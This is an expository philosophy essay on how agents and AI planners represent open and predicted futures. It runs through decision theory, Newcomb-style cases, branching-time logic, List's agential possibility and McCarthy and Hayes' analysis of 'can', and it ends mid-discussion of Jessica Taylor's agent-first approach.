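# How agents represent open and predicted futures in choice and planning

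## What it means for a future to be open or predicted

People who face a choice compare several futures and treat each as one they could bring about. An observer may still be able to predict which future will occur, and often the choosers could too. Anyone who builds a theory of choice or a machine that plans therefore has to decide how to represent an act that looks open to the chooser and predictable to an observer.

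Ana goes to work by either train or car. A colleague has seen her arrive by train on 90 of the last 100 mornings, so he gives a probability of 0.9 that she will take the train tomorrow. At breakfast, Ana instead considers what would happen if she took the train and what would happen if she drove. She could count past mornings too, but she would still have to decide how to travel.

In *Determining the Future*, the philosopher Soteriou describes predicting and deciding as different attitudes towards the future. A person who predicts an event can wait for it, even if it is her own act, but a person who has decided to act cannot just wait, because her expectation comes true only if she does something. She may also change her plan without new evidence, whereas she should not change her belief about when the tide comes in unless her evidence changes.

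### Three senses of "open"

Ana's morning is physically open if the laws of nature and the present state of the world together allow more than one continuation. It is epistemically open if nobody knows which continuation will occur. It is open in the practical sense if what happens depends on a choice Ana has yet to make.

Most people feel that the future is open in a way the past is not, and Torre argues in *The Open Future* that this feeling has most to do with what we take to be in our power. Ignorance does not explain it, because an amnesiac who knew as little about her past as about her future would still regard the past as fixed, and a man who knows he will have porridge tomorrow can still regard his breakfast as open. Torre also rejects indeterminism as the explanation, since people would probably keep the intuition if the world turned out to be deterministic, and indeterministic laws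 are compatible with several pasts as well as several futures. Nor does he define openness as a lack of truth-value in statements about the future, because many philosophers accept that such statements are already true or false but still call the future open. He concedes that a critic could call the intuition a mistake in a deterministic world, and that the everyday notion may be a jumble of different ideas.

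Ana's case shows that a future can be open in one sense but not in another. Suppose she has taken the train on each of the last thousand mornings, and her colleague now knows she will take it today. The future is epistemically closed for him, but it still depends on whether she picks up the car keys. Conversely, a random equipment fault on the line may be open physically and epistemically, but none of Ana's choices affects it. Now suppose the car's battery died overnight and Ana has not noticed. She will weigh driving against the train as usual, although she cannot drive. *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (Kapitan, 1986) allows for such mistakes, since a deliberator only assumes that her alternatives are open and may be wrong. From here on, "practical openness" refers to a feature of how the agent represents the future.

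A determined act is more puzzling. Suppose that physics fixes everything, including Ana's brain, and that only the train is physically possible this morning. Can driving still be an option for her? The physicist Rovelli (2024), in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, approaches the question through a deterministic chess program on a laptop. The position on the board and the program's state fix its next move. The laptop can't store every possible game, so the program chooses a move by computing how the game would go after different moves and comparing the results. Although the move is already determined, the program would not make one without this comparison. The past determines the move through the calculation, so the move depends on both.

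Likewise, if Ana takes the train because she compared the two journeys and judged the train better, then the past led to that journey partly through her comparison. Driving was an option for her in the sense that matters to deliberation, because she treated it as something she could do and weighed it.

The chess program shows that a comparison of alternatives can be a working part of a deterministic process. Whether a person can consistently deliberate while *believing* that her act is determined is a further matter, and here philosophers disagree. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* contrasts two positions. Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet hold that deliberation commits a person to libertarian free will, the kind that determinism would rule out. Daniel Dennett and Kapitan hold that it commits her only to an epistemic openness that determinism leaves untouched. (The philosopher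 Christian List takes another route, on which several futures can be possible at the level at which we describe agents even if only one is possible at the level of physics.)

Kapitan states the disagreement more exactly. He imagines a hiker at a fork who says that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses. This suggests a first condition, that an agent takes an act to be open only if she presumes that she would do it if and only if she chose to. The case of Nadia, in an ice cream shop, shows that this condition is not enough. She believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to, but also that her dislike of the taste and her fear of a rash will cause her not to choose it, so she no longer treats it as open. She lacks a sense that the act is contingent. Kapitan defines an act as contingent relative to a set of conditions S if neither the act nor its omission follows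 from S. The dispute is then about what belongs in S. If S must contain every condition up to the present moment, as Taylor's side requires, a determinist who deliberates contradicts herself. If S contains only what the agent herself takes as settled, she can believe that *something* already fixes her choice and still deliberate, because she does not know which way it is fixed. Nadia's case fits the narrower set, since the option is closed for her by her belief about what the causes will lead her to choose. Under that test, the colleague's 0.9 does not close either journey, because neither follows from it.

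### Acts, outcomes and expected value

Decision theorists use a few terms to describe Ana's problem. An *act* is something an agent can do, and an *option* is an act that the agent treats as one she could perform and compares with others before choosing. A *state* is a way the world might be in respects that matter to the result. An act and a state together give an *outcome*, such as arriving late by car. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability, and a *utility* is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. A *policy* is a rule that gives an act, or probabilities of acts, for each situation, such as "take the train unless it snows" or "take the train with probability 0.9". The colleague also uses the number 0.9, but he uses it to forecast what Ana will do, while she would use it in this policy to decide what to do.

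The *expected value* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose Ana gives arriving on time a utility of 10 and arriving late 0, and thinks she would be on time with probability 0.8 by train and 0.6 by car. The train then has an expected value of 8 and the car 6, and neither calculation uses her colleague's forecast.

The probability an agent assigns to each state has to vary with the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for a similar case. If the chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.2 without, and the utilities count the fun lost by studying,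 then studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6. Everyone agrees that the probabilities should somehow depend on the act, but not on what kind of dependence this should be.

### Conditioning and intervening

Let the colleague run a small scheme for rail commuters. Each evening he guesses who will come by train the next day and leaves a 10-euro lunch voucher in the desk of each person he expects. They keep it however they travel. He is a good guesser, because he notices who looks up the timetable before going home. On mornings when Ana took the train she found a voucher 90% of the time, and on mornings when she drove, 10% of the time. Leave punctuality aside, and say that the comfort of the car is worth 1 euro to her. Her payoffs in euros are then:

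| | Voucher in the desk | No voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | 0 |
| Drive | 11 | 1 |

*Conditioning* on an act means updating beliefs as if one had learned that the act is performed. If Ana learns that she drives this morning, she gains evidence about what her colleague saw last night, and her credence in a voucher falls to 0.1. In symbols, P(s | a) is P(s and a) divided by P(a).

*Intervening* with an act means setting it from outside the model, so that it carries no evidence about its own causes. This takes a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Here one arrow runs from Ana's plans the evening before to the voucher, and another runs from those plans to her journey. The graph splits the joint probability into factors, one for each variable given its direct causes:

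P(plans) × P(voucher | plans) × P(journey | plans)

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), intervening on a variable means ignoring the arrows that lead into it, and so deleting its factor from the product. Deleting P(journey | plans) and setting the journey to "drive" leaves the probability of a voucher unchanged. If Ana shares her colleague's forecast of 0.9 for the train, that probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The operation, written do(a), is undefined without the graph, while conditioning needs only the probabilities.

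Each operation yields a rule for ranking acts. Evidential decision theory uses conditioning:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) U(a, s), summed over states s

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) points out that a person or a machine can use this as a literal procedure, computing the sum for every act and performing the act with the highest result. Acts with probability zero are excluded, because the calculation divides by P(a). The rule therefore requires the agent to have credences about which option she will choose. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that no deliberating agent can have such credences.

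Causal decision theory uses probabilities of states that the act does not causally affect:

V(a) = Σ P(k) U(a, k), summed over such states k

Brian Skyrms and David Lewis developed such versions of the theory in the early 1980s. Robert Stalnaker had earlier proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do a, s would hold". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions agree when their background assumptions hold. In terms of graphs, the agent replaces P(s | a) with P(s | do(a)). An agent who is unsure which graph is right can average over the candidates, weighting each by her credence in it. *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium* (2019) derives such a rule.

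The same agent may well need both operations. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) defines an action as an intervention paired with a set of variables to observe, so the agent sets something and then updates on what she sees. For example, Ana sets her route and then updates on the traffic she meets.

### Where the two rules disagree

On the evidential rule, the train is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 euros and driving is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, so Ana takes the train. On the causal rule, the train is worth 0.82 × 10 = 8.2 and driving is worth 0.82 × 11 + 0.18 × 1 = 9.2, so she drives. On this rule, driving is worth 1 euro more whatever probability she gives to the voucher, so the 0.82 does not affect the ranking.

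The rules disagree only if the colleague's guess varies with what she does, so a good overall record of prediction is not enough. A colleague who guessed "train" every evening would also be right on 90 mornings out of 100, but his vouchers would carry no information about which mornings she drives, and both rules would favor the car.

The voucher scheme is a small version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds a thousand. A reliable predictor has put a million in the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take it alone; otherwise she left it empty. For an agent who trusts the predictor at 95%, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the evidential value of taking one box at 950,000 and of taking both at 51,000. The causal rule favors taking both boxes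 at any level of trust.

Defenders of the evidential answer argue that people who take one box nearly always leave rich, just as Ana would find more vouchers on her train days over many mornings. Defenders of the causal answer reply that business-class passengers are also richer than other passengers, but flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. They add that a friend who had looked inside Ana's desk would tell her to drive, whatever the friend had found there. Neither argument persuades the other side much, because each appeals to its own side's standard. Evidential theorists want the act whose performance would be the best news, while causal theorists want the act with the best effects.

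Some evidential theorists deny that the rules disagree in realistic cases. If Ana remembers whether she looked up the timetable, she already has the evidence that her colleague used. Her choice this morning is then no further evidence about the voucher, so P(voucher | train) equals P(voucher | drive), and conditioning also favors the car. This argument is called the "tickle defense", after the noticeable inner sign that is supposed to provide the evidence. It requires Ana to know the relevant cause. The standard objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that some agents do not know their own motives well enough, or do not know how those motives produce their choices.

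When Ana conditions, her model also keeps the link between her habits and her journey, so it still forecasts her own act, whereas intervening cuts that link. Christopher Hitchcock, a philosopher of causation, recommends cutting it as a pretense, with a deliberating agent reasoning as though nothing caused her act. Huw Price, whom Soteriou discusses, divides a deliberator's picture of the future into "options", the alternatives she is choosing among, and "fixtures", everything she does not treat as a matter of choice in that deliberation. The timetable and the voucher are fixtures for Ana. Her journey is not, although both she and her colleague can forecast it. Soteriou raises the worry that better prediction might keep adding fixtures until no options remained. So what must an agent's model leave unsettled for choosing to make a difference, and how much can it predict, including the agent's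 own acts?

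## Branching trees of possible futures

A model can leave Ana's journey unsettled by representing time as a tree. The trunk is what has already happened, and each branch from breakfast onwards is a way the morning could continue. Saul Kripke sketched this structure in a letter to the logician Arthur Prior in September 1958, and Prior developed it through the 1960s.

### Moments and histories

A *moment* is the state of the whole world at an instant. A tree is a set of moments ordered by the relation "earlier than". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) gives two conditions that produce the tree shape. If two different moments both come before a third, one of the two comes before the other, so each moment has only one past. Any two moments on separate branches share an earlier moment, so all moments belong to one tree. A *history* is a complete path through the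 tree, a line of moments to which no other moment can be added.

Call Ana's breakfast *m*, and suppose that four histories run through it:

| History | Journey | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | Train | No |
| h2 | Train | Yes |
| h3 | Drive | No |
| h4 | Drive | Yes |

The four histories are identical through breakfast. h1 and h2 remain identical for some time after that, until a signal fails in one but not the other.

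A statement is *historically possible* at m if it is true on at least one history through m, and *settled* at m if it is true on all of them. The past is always settled. If Ana's colleague left a voucher in her desk last night, it is there on all four histories. Ana doesn't know whether he did, but that doesn't add a branch. The philosophers Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu insist on this because they want branches to represent what can still happen, whereas a present situation could have had any number of pasts "for all one knows". Ana is instead unsure which of two moments she is at, one with a voucher in the desk and one without. A causal decision theorist holds the voucher fixed and varies the journey, in effect comparing branches that leave the same moment.

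### Three readings of "will"

Suppose that at m the colleague says, "In an hour Ana will be on the train." Whether he is right depends on how we read the sentence. Prior worked out two readings of such sentences and named them after William of Ockham and Charles Sanders Peirce. Richmond Thomason added a third in 1970.

On the *Ockhamist* reading, "in n hours it will be that p" is true at m on a history h if and only if p is true n hours after m along h. The colleague's prediction is therefore true on h1 and h2 and false on h3 and h4.

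On the *Peircean* reading, the same sentence is true at m if and only if p is true n hours after m on *every* history through m. Ana drives on h3 and h4, so the prediction is false. "In an hour Ana will not be on the train" is also false, because she is on the train on h1 and h2. Prior thought that nothing is truly going to happen until it can no longer be prevented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Branching Time* point out that the Peircean "will" amounts to "it is settled that it will" in Ockhamist terms.

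Thomason's *supervaluations* keep the Ockhamist rule for each history and then define truth at a moment m. A sentence is true at m if it is true on all histories through m, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

| Said at m, about an hour later | Ockhamist, on h1 | Ockhamist, on h3 | Peircean | Supervaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She will be on the train | True | False | False | Neither |
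| She will not be on the train | False | True | False | Neither |
| Either she will be or she will not be | True | True | False | True |

The bottom row is awkward for the Peircean, because "either she will or she won't" sounds like a tautology. The Peircean reading also breaks a principle people use in looking back: if Ana is on the train now, then an hour ago it was true that she would be. Patrick Todd, who defends a view of this kind, doubts the principle anyway and is happy to give it up. Supervaluations preserve both principles, but they make the "either–or" sentence true even though neither half is true.

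The Ockhamist has a different problem, because no one can say at breakfast whether the colleague is right until someone picks a history. Some philosophers therefore mark one history as the actual one, which Belnap and Mitchell Green called the "thin red line". The prediction is then already true or false, while the other histories remain possible, so the tree represents both an open future and a predicted one.

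The marking causes trouble away from the line. If every moment gets its own marked continuation, suppose the line from m runs through the train. On h3, a passenger in Ana's car would have to call the breakfast prediction true while watching Ana drive. John MacFarlane raised this objection with an example about the weather. On his own view, truth depends also on the moment from which somebody assesses the sentence. At breakfast the prediction is neither true nor false, but a fellow passenger on the train an hour later can correctly say that it was true. (Computer scientists who verify programs use close relatives of Prior's two logics, and planning programs grow trees of this shape as they search.)

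### Betting on a free act

If predictions about free acts are all false, or at least not true, it is hard to see why anyone would bet on them. The colleague assigns a probability of 0.9 to Ana taking the train. A Peircean who evaluates "Ana will take the train" as false should apparently assign zero both to that prediction and to "Ana will not take the train".

Seymour, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and Betting*, replies that a sentence can be false now and still become true. She treats "will" as covering all possible futures, so the prediction is false at breakfast because some of those futures don't include the train. But "there is a 90% chance that she will take the train" can be true at breakfast because it describes the present. It means that 90% of the futures now possible include the train.

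Iacona and Iaquinto (2023), in *Postsemantic Peirceanism*, define the *credibility* of a sentence at a moment as the sum of the chances of the histories on which it holds. With the colleague's 0.9 for the train, and Ana's own 0.8 and 0.6 for being on time by train and by car, the chances of h1 to h4 are 0.72, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.04. "Ana will take the train" then has credibility 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.9, and "Ana will be on time" has 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. Counting histories can't be quite the right method, since two of the four contain the train and that would give 50%.

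This calculation would fail on Prior's original version, where the prediction is false on all four histories and the sum is zero. Iacona and Iaquinto avoid this by keeping the Ockhamist rule for "will", which makes the prediction true on h1 and h2. They require truth on every history only when they define truth at a moment, so the prediction is still false at breakfast, as Peirceans want. The drawback is that the colleague is 90% confident in a sentence he counts as false, so his confidence no longer measures how likely he thinks the sentence is to be true now.

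In Seymour's example, a bookmaker called Sheila refuses to pay a winning customer because "the Colts will win" wasn't true when he said it. Seymour answers with Belnap and Green's idea that a bettor takes on a stake that binds him however things turn out. A ticket that pays 10 euros if Ana takes the train is worth 9 euros to her colleague, because it pays on histories whose chances add up to 0.9. Whether the prediction was true at breakfast doesn't affect that value. People who believe in settled future truths also have to distinguish a prediction's truth from its chance of coming true. On their view, it was already true when a losing player bought his lottery ticket that he would lose, even though nobody had rigged the lottery.

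I think this resolves the worry about betting, although it takes the chances for granted. The tree contains no probabilities. The colleague's 0.9 comes from counting past mornings, and a libertarian about free will may doubt that a free act has any objective chance for that count to estimate.

### Adding an agent

So far the tree doesn't distinguish what Ana does from what happens to her. She can pick the train, but she can't pick h1 over h2, because she doesn't control the signal. Belnap, Perloff and Xu, and separately John Horty, capture this difference in a logic of "seeing to it that", or *stit* for short.

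The logic divides the histories through a moment into *choice cells* for each agent. Every history falls into exactly one cell, and histories in the same cell are ones that the agent's present choice doesn't separate. Two histories that only divide later must share a cell, since no choice made now could tell them apart. At m, Ana has two cells:

- Train = {h1, h2}
- Drive = {h3, h4}

To choose is to restrict the future to one of these cells. There are several ways to define "sees to it that" from them. One operator takes its name from Brian Chellas, whose early proposal Chellas himself, in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, set beside Belnap and Perloff's theory. Its truth condition is:

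[Ana cstit: A] is true at m on h if and only if A is true at m on every history in the same cell as h.

In other words, her choice guarantees A. The *deliberative* operator, which Belnap and Horty (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, apply to omission, ability and obligation, needs something more:

[Ana dstit: A] is true at m on h if and only if [Ana cstit: A] is true at m on h and A is false at m on at least one history through m.

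The extra clause requires that A was not already settled. Suppose there is a voucher in the desk and Ana chooses the train:

| A | Chellas operator | Deliberative operator |
|---|---|---|
| In an hour she will be on the train | True | True |
| She will have no delay | False | False |
| She will travel to work | True | False |
| There is a voucher in the desk | True | False |

Ana will travel to work on all four histories, so her choice of the train guarantees this only in the sense that nothing could have prevented it. The voucher is settled in the same way. The Chellas operator counts both as results of her choice, which is convenient in logic but odd as a description of an action. If Ana chooses to drive instead, the top row becomes false under both operators and the other three rows don't change.

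Avoiding a delay is historically possible, since no delay occurs on h1 and h3. But neither cell consists only of histories without delay, so Ana can't see to it that she avoids one. An agent therefore can't always secure a future that is open. The logic also leaves out much of what matters to Ana's decision, because it covers only guarantees. The train raises her probability of being on time from 0.6 to 0.8, and neither operator represents this difference. To compare her options, she still needs probabilities within each cell.

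### Branches in a deterministic world

Most philosophers who use trees think that the world is indeterministic. If it is deterministic, the complete physical state at breakfast has only one continuation, so only one history runs through m and Ana has only one cell. Since there is no other history through m on which a claim could be false, the deliberative operator is never true of her, and on this account she never does anything.

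The branches could instead represent those of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which is deterministic at the fundamental level and holds that every branch really occurs. David Lewis objected that if all the branches of a tree occur, it makes no sense to wonder which way things will go, since they will go both ways. Believers in many worlds can accept that consequence, but this reading of the branches does not explain how Ana settles on one journey rather than the other.

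List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, looks for the branches at the level of psychology. He begins with the standard argument that determinism excludes free will, and spells out an assumption that it usually leaves unstated:

1. Free will requires that more than one course of action is possible for the agent.
2. If determinism is true, only one future sequence of events is physically possible at any time.
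3. If only one sequence of events is physically possible, only one course of action is possible for the agent.
4. So free will and determinism are incompatible.

List accepts the requirement of alternatives and the definition of determinism, but he rejects the link in step 3. A theory of human behavior describes people by what they believe, want and intend, together with their visible surroundings. List calls a state described this way an *agential state*. It can't vary unless something physical varies, but many physical states can realise the same agential state. Two physically possible histories can therefore match at the agential level up to some time and then diverge. A course of action is *agentially possible* at a time if some physically possible history contains it and matches the agent's actual history, at the agential level, up to that time.

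Four physical microstates of Ana and her kitchen are enough to show this:

| Microstate at breakfast | Coarse state | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| a | Undecided | Train |
| b | Undecided | Drive |
| c | Set on the train | Train |
| d | Set on the train | Train |

Each microstate has exactly one future, so the physics is deterministic. Suppose that the histories leading to a and b also look alike at the coarse level. Then "undecided" has two possible futures, and Ana can take the train or drive. "Set on the train" has only one future, although two microstates realise it, so coarse description does not always create a fork. List accepts that a deterministic psychology would rule out free will as he defines it. He also notes that probabilities over the physical histories yield probabilities for the coarse ones. If 90% of the weight on "undecided" belongs to microstates that lead to the train,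 the colleague's forecast is correct and both journeys are still agentially possible.

List argues that Ana's choice need not be a fluke just because her agential state allowed either journey, since an act can be possible without being rational. Ana could drive, but if the train is the only option that fits her beliefs and desires, she takes it for her own reasons.

The more serious objection is that the fork reflects only ignorance of physical detail, which differs from an agent's uncertainty about its own policy. Someone who knew Ana was in microstate a would know she was going to take the train. The critic concludes that List has defined free will into existence by leaving out the facts that determine what Ana will do.

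List answers that the sciences of human behavior can't do without agents who choose among several options, and that our best theories of a subject are our best guide to what is real in it. Beliefs and desires don't appear in physics either, and few people conclude from this that they are unreal. In *Agential possibilities* (2023), List adds that the physical description is not the only correct one. The same system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another, so we can't say whether the world is deterministic without specifying a level.

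This partly answers the charge of ignorance, because the coarse state still has two continuations under the laws after somebody learns that a is the case. But a critic can ask instead what Ana is able to do. She has no say in whether she is in a or b, and no physically possible future leads from a to driving. List would reply that "can" always means "can in view of certain facts", an idea he takes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. When we ask what a person can do, he says, the relevant facts are those in a theory of agency, which exclude the full physical state. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a simple probabilistic model on assumptions he thinks List is committed to, and argues that in this model physical determinism rules out doing otherwise even at the agential level.

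## How a planner marks futures as reachable

List's critic wanted to know what Ana is able to do. A planning program has to answer a narrower version of that question before it can act, and it does so on a deterministic machine. The simplest planners were among the first AI programs, and a reader can work through one by hand.

### Forward search

A planner starts with a present state, a goal state and a list of actions, each of which leads from one state to another. It searches for a series of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. In *forward chaining*, it works outward from the present state and records each state it finds a way to reach.

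Suppose Ana's phone runs such a planner over six states, with these actions:

| From | Action | To | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Walk | Station | 10 |
| Home | Drive | Ring road | 15 |
| Station | Take line 1 | Office | 25 |
| Station | Take line 2 | Depot | 20 |
| Ring road | Drive on | Office | 30 |
| Ferry landing | Take the ferry | Office | 5 |

The planner labels Home "reachable" because Ana is there. It looks up the two actions listed for Home, treats both as available without any further check, and puts the label on the states they lead to. From those states it goes on to Depot and Office. In symbols, R₀ = {Home}, and each later collection Rₖ₊₁ is Rₖ together with every state to which a listed action leads from a state in Rₖ:

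- R₁ = {Home, Station, Ring road}
- R₂ = {Home, Station, Ring road, Depot, Office}

After each round, the planner tests whether the goal is in the collection. Office is in R₂, so there is a plan. A program that needs just any plan can stop there, but this one compares the two plans it has found, which take 35 minutes by train and 45 by car. It returns "walk", the first step of the quicker plan.

A third round would add nothing. The ferry landing never gets the label, although the shortest last leg starts there, because no listed action leads to it from anywhere Ana can get to. (A *backward-chaining* planner, which starts from the goal and collects states that lead to it, would find the landing at once and never look at the depot.)

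### What "could" reports

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, argues that people have an instinctive planner of this kind, and that "I could" is how its label feels from the inside. Someone who knows the way to San Francisco feels that she could go there any time she wanted, even while she waits to see whether going would help. The label spreads from acts to their consequences. Throwing a rock is labeled reachable from the outset, and a thrown rock will break the window, so breaking the window is labeled reachable too. "I could reach X" therefore means "I could reach X by doing Y, if I wanted to."

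The planner also needs a label for what it has ruled out. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody wants to cover a board with dominoes that each take up two adjacent squares. If she colors the squares alternately in two colors, she sees that every domino must cover one square of each color. She can then rule out covering any board with unequal numbers of the two, without spending hours trying arrangements. Yudkowsky thinks that people who hear that the world is deterministic take this to mean that every act except one has the "ruled out" label. That clashes with the range of plans they seem to have, so they conclude that determinism leaves no room for choice.

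On Yudkowsky's account, a man could jump off a cliff even though it is physically impossible that he will. The jump is on his list of acts, but his brain is such that he will never choose it. Yudkowsky separates this "could" from the one in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses a small probability, not an act the speaker could choose.

He also claims that a search algorithm, like Rovelli's chess program, can't save effort by going straight to the output it will give. Ana's phone has to work out both the drive and the train journey before it returns "walk", and information about which of the two outputs it will give isn't available to the program until the comparison is over.

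His claim holds for programs that search, but some programs choose well without searching. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, John McCarthy (2005), one of the founders of AI, points out that tic-tac-toe has few enough positions for a program to look up each move in a table. He also cites programs by Ken Thompson that play chess endings with five or fewer pieces this way. A program that uses a table may look the same from outside as one that searches, although it compares nothing during the game. Filling in the table may have taken a great deal of search, but evolution can produce a good response without any creature comparing anything, as it did with the blink reflex. So only an agent that chooses by comparison has to work through acts it won't perform.

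### A branching theory inside a deterministic one

McCarthy calls choice by comparison "simple deterministic free will" and divides it into two parts. The first is a function, Result(a, s), that gives the situation following action *a* in situation *s*. It covers every action and doesn't specify which one occurs. The second is a rule that the agent performs whichever action has the result it prefers. His example is greedy John, who will have 2 million dollars if he does A1 and 1 million if he does A2, and who always prefers more money. The function alone implies nothing about what John does, but together with the rule it implies that he does A1. The branching is in the theory John uses to calculate, rather than in time itself, where logicians put it.

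Tables and searches can produce the same behavior, so McCarthy makes free will in this sense depend on internal structure. He nevertheless suggests an experiment in which an ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces down past six baffles to either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 combinations. If the ape trains on 32 of them and then gets the other 32 right without more trial and error, it has probably followed the bounces in its head, since memorized responses to the first 32 wouldn't help it with the rest. This isn't conclusive, because an animal might learn a general rule linking the baffles to the lever without imagining any bounce.

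### Cutting the wires

McCarthy had been analyzing the word "can" since the 1960s. He and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes wanted a program that could show it had alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) model the world as a set of connected automata, simple machines whose next state depends on their present state and the signals they receive. They determine what one automaton can do by disconnecting its output wires and feeding in signals from outside. The automaton *can* bring about a condition if some sequence of those signals would put the system into a state that meets the condition. This is an intervention, because the signals no longer depend on the automaton that used to send them.

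They give an example with three automata, all starting in state 0. At each tick, automaton 2 adds to its own state the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3. Automaton 1 sends 2 at the first tick and 1 at every tick after that. Automaton 3 always sends 0. Automaton 2 therefore jumps from 0 to 2, and since its state never decreases, it will never be in state 1. If we cut the wire from automaton 1 and send 1 at the first tick instead of 2, automaton 2 goes to state 1. Cutting the wire from automaton 3 instead doesn't work, because the 2 from automaton 1 still arrives. So automaton 3 can't put automaton 2 in state 1. Automaton 1 can but won't, a case McCarthy (2000) summed up as "I can, but I won't" when he revised the analysis.

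On the morning when Ana's car battery was dead, her mental planner would have marked the ring road as reachable. If "I could drive" only reported that label, it would have been true. Most people would say she was mistaken, and the wire test gives the same answer, since no way of turning the key would have started the car. The label is better understood as a belief about what the wires would do, which can be false. McCarthy similarly distinguishes the set of results an agent can achieve, which depends mainly on its position in the world, from the agent's knowledge of that set. A chess program can achieve many results, but it scores its moves one at a time and, unlike a human player, doesn't use the fact that its position is cramped, with few moves that avoid disaster.

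McCarthy and Hayes consider two definitions of what a system can achieve when it also receives inputs from outside. Under the first, one fixed sequence of outputs must succeed whatever those inputs are. The second lets the outputs depend on the inputs, as a policy does. If a signal failure may stop the trains and an accident may block the ring road, neither journey guarantees that Ana arrives on time, so the first definition doesn't count her as able to. But if the two never happen on the same day and she can check before leaving, the second does, because she can take whichever route is open.

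Gary Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) applies the same idea to a simulated world in which an agent has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The agent works out that moving left would end in a fall, so it moves right. This reasoning is why it doesn't fall. Drescher compares the objection that the agent made no choice because the program already fixed the outcome to the objection that a computer never really adds because the sum was fixed in advance.

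Drescher then goes further than McCarthy and Hayes would. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and consider whether its state a billion years ago was one from which the laws of physics lead to Drescher raising his right hand now. It was such a state if he raises his hand, and not otherwise. He can't change or cause the ancient state, but he says he has as much choice about whether it was of that kind as he has about raising his hand. The wire test gives a different answer, because feeding signals into his arm alters nothing in the past. A planner's answer depends on what its designer puts in the "To" column of its table. Drescher's answer rests on the relation "what would be the case if", and he admits that he has no complete theory of it.

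### Whether "reachable" assumes too much

Yudkowsky challenged his readers to explain "could" without using "can", "possible" or any synonym. The algorithm defines "reachable" without relying on such a word. A state is reachable if it belongs to one of the collections R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, which the planner builds by looking up rows in a table. But each row is a claim about what *would* happen if Ana took an action, and she is about to take only one of the two actions listed for Home. Yudkowsky has therefore explained "could" in terms of "would", without explaining what makes it true that driving would put her on the ring road in 15 minutes on a morning when she walks.

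McCarthy and Hayes use equations to determine what would happen if an automaton sent a different signal. The equation for automaton 2 gives its next state for every signal it might receive, including one that automaton 1 never sends at that moment. However, this requires first dividing the world into automata, and different divisions give different answers. In their example, two Martians look at a room full of people. One sees several persons. The other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another, and so disagrees about who can do what. The first Martian can reply that a head interacts far more with its own body than with other heads. McCarthy and Hayes support this reply with a counting argument. Very few automata split into two parts that exchange only a few kinds of signal, so one that splits this way is very unlikely to do so in a second, unrelated way. They conclude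 that the everyday division into people and things almost certainly has an objective, preferred status.

The argument counts against dividing a person into head and body, but it doesn't single out one correct division. A person also divides neatly into muscles, nerves and brain, and McCarthy and Hayes use these divisions to show how the meaning of "can" shifts. If the division is at the joints, a man can jump over a building, since suitable motions of his joints would take him over it. If it is where the nerves meet the muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned, because the right nerve signals would do it. If it separates off an imagined organ of will that only issues decisions, he can't dial the President's secret number, because he doesn't know it. Even that division fails to capture "I can't go without saying goodbye, because this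 would hurt the child's feelings." If the division were narrowed further, a person would eventually be able to do only what he actually does, and the word would be useless. McCarthy and Hayes accept several notions of "can", each useful for some purpose.

The planner marked the primitive acts "walk" and "drive" as available because they were on its list. Yudkowsky replies that it has to take some acts as available, or the search would have nowhere to begin. That explains why a planner needs a list, but not what belongs on it. If someone added "fly to the ferry landing, 1 minute" to the table, the phone would recommend it. The search doesn't check the acts on its list, so that check has to come from outside, from engineering or experience.

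Reachability is also broader than practical openness. Nadia could have chocolate in the ice cream shop in Yudkowsky's sense, because ordering it is on her list of acts, but Kapitan counted it as closed to her. McCarthy allows for this difference by observing that people often remove acts with obviously bad consequences from their list before they deliberate. They say of a removed act, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't." The options in a deliberation are the acts that remain on the list.

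### Starting from agency

Yudkowsky, McCarthy and Drescher begin with a mechanism and ask how it comes to have alternatives. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor instead begins with an agent that can observe, compute and act, and explains causes and physical laws by the tests such an agent could make. The agent can refute "If I strike this match, it will light" by striking the match and seeing no flame. "I will take the train" can't be a law for Ana, because she can refute it by driving. Nor can "I will do whatever this program outputs", if she can run the program first and then do something else.

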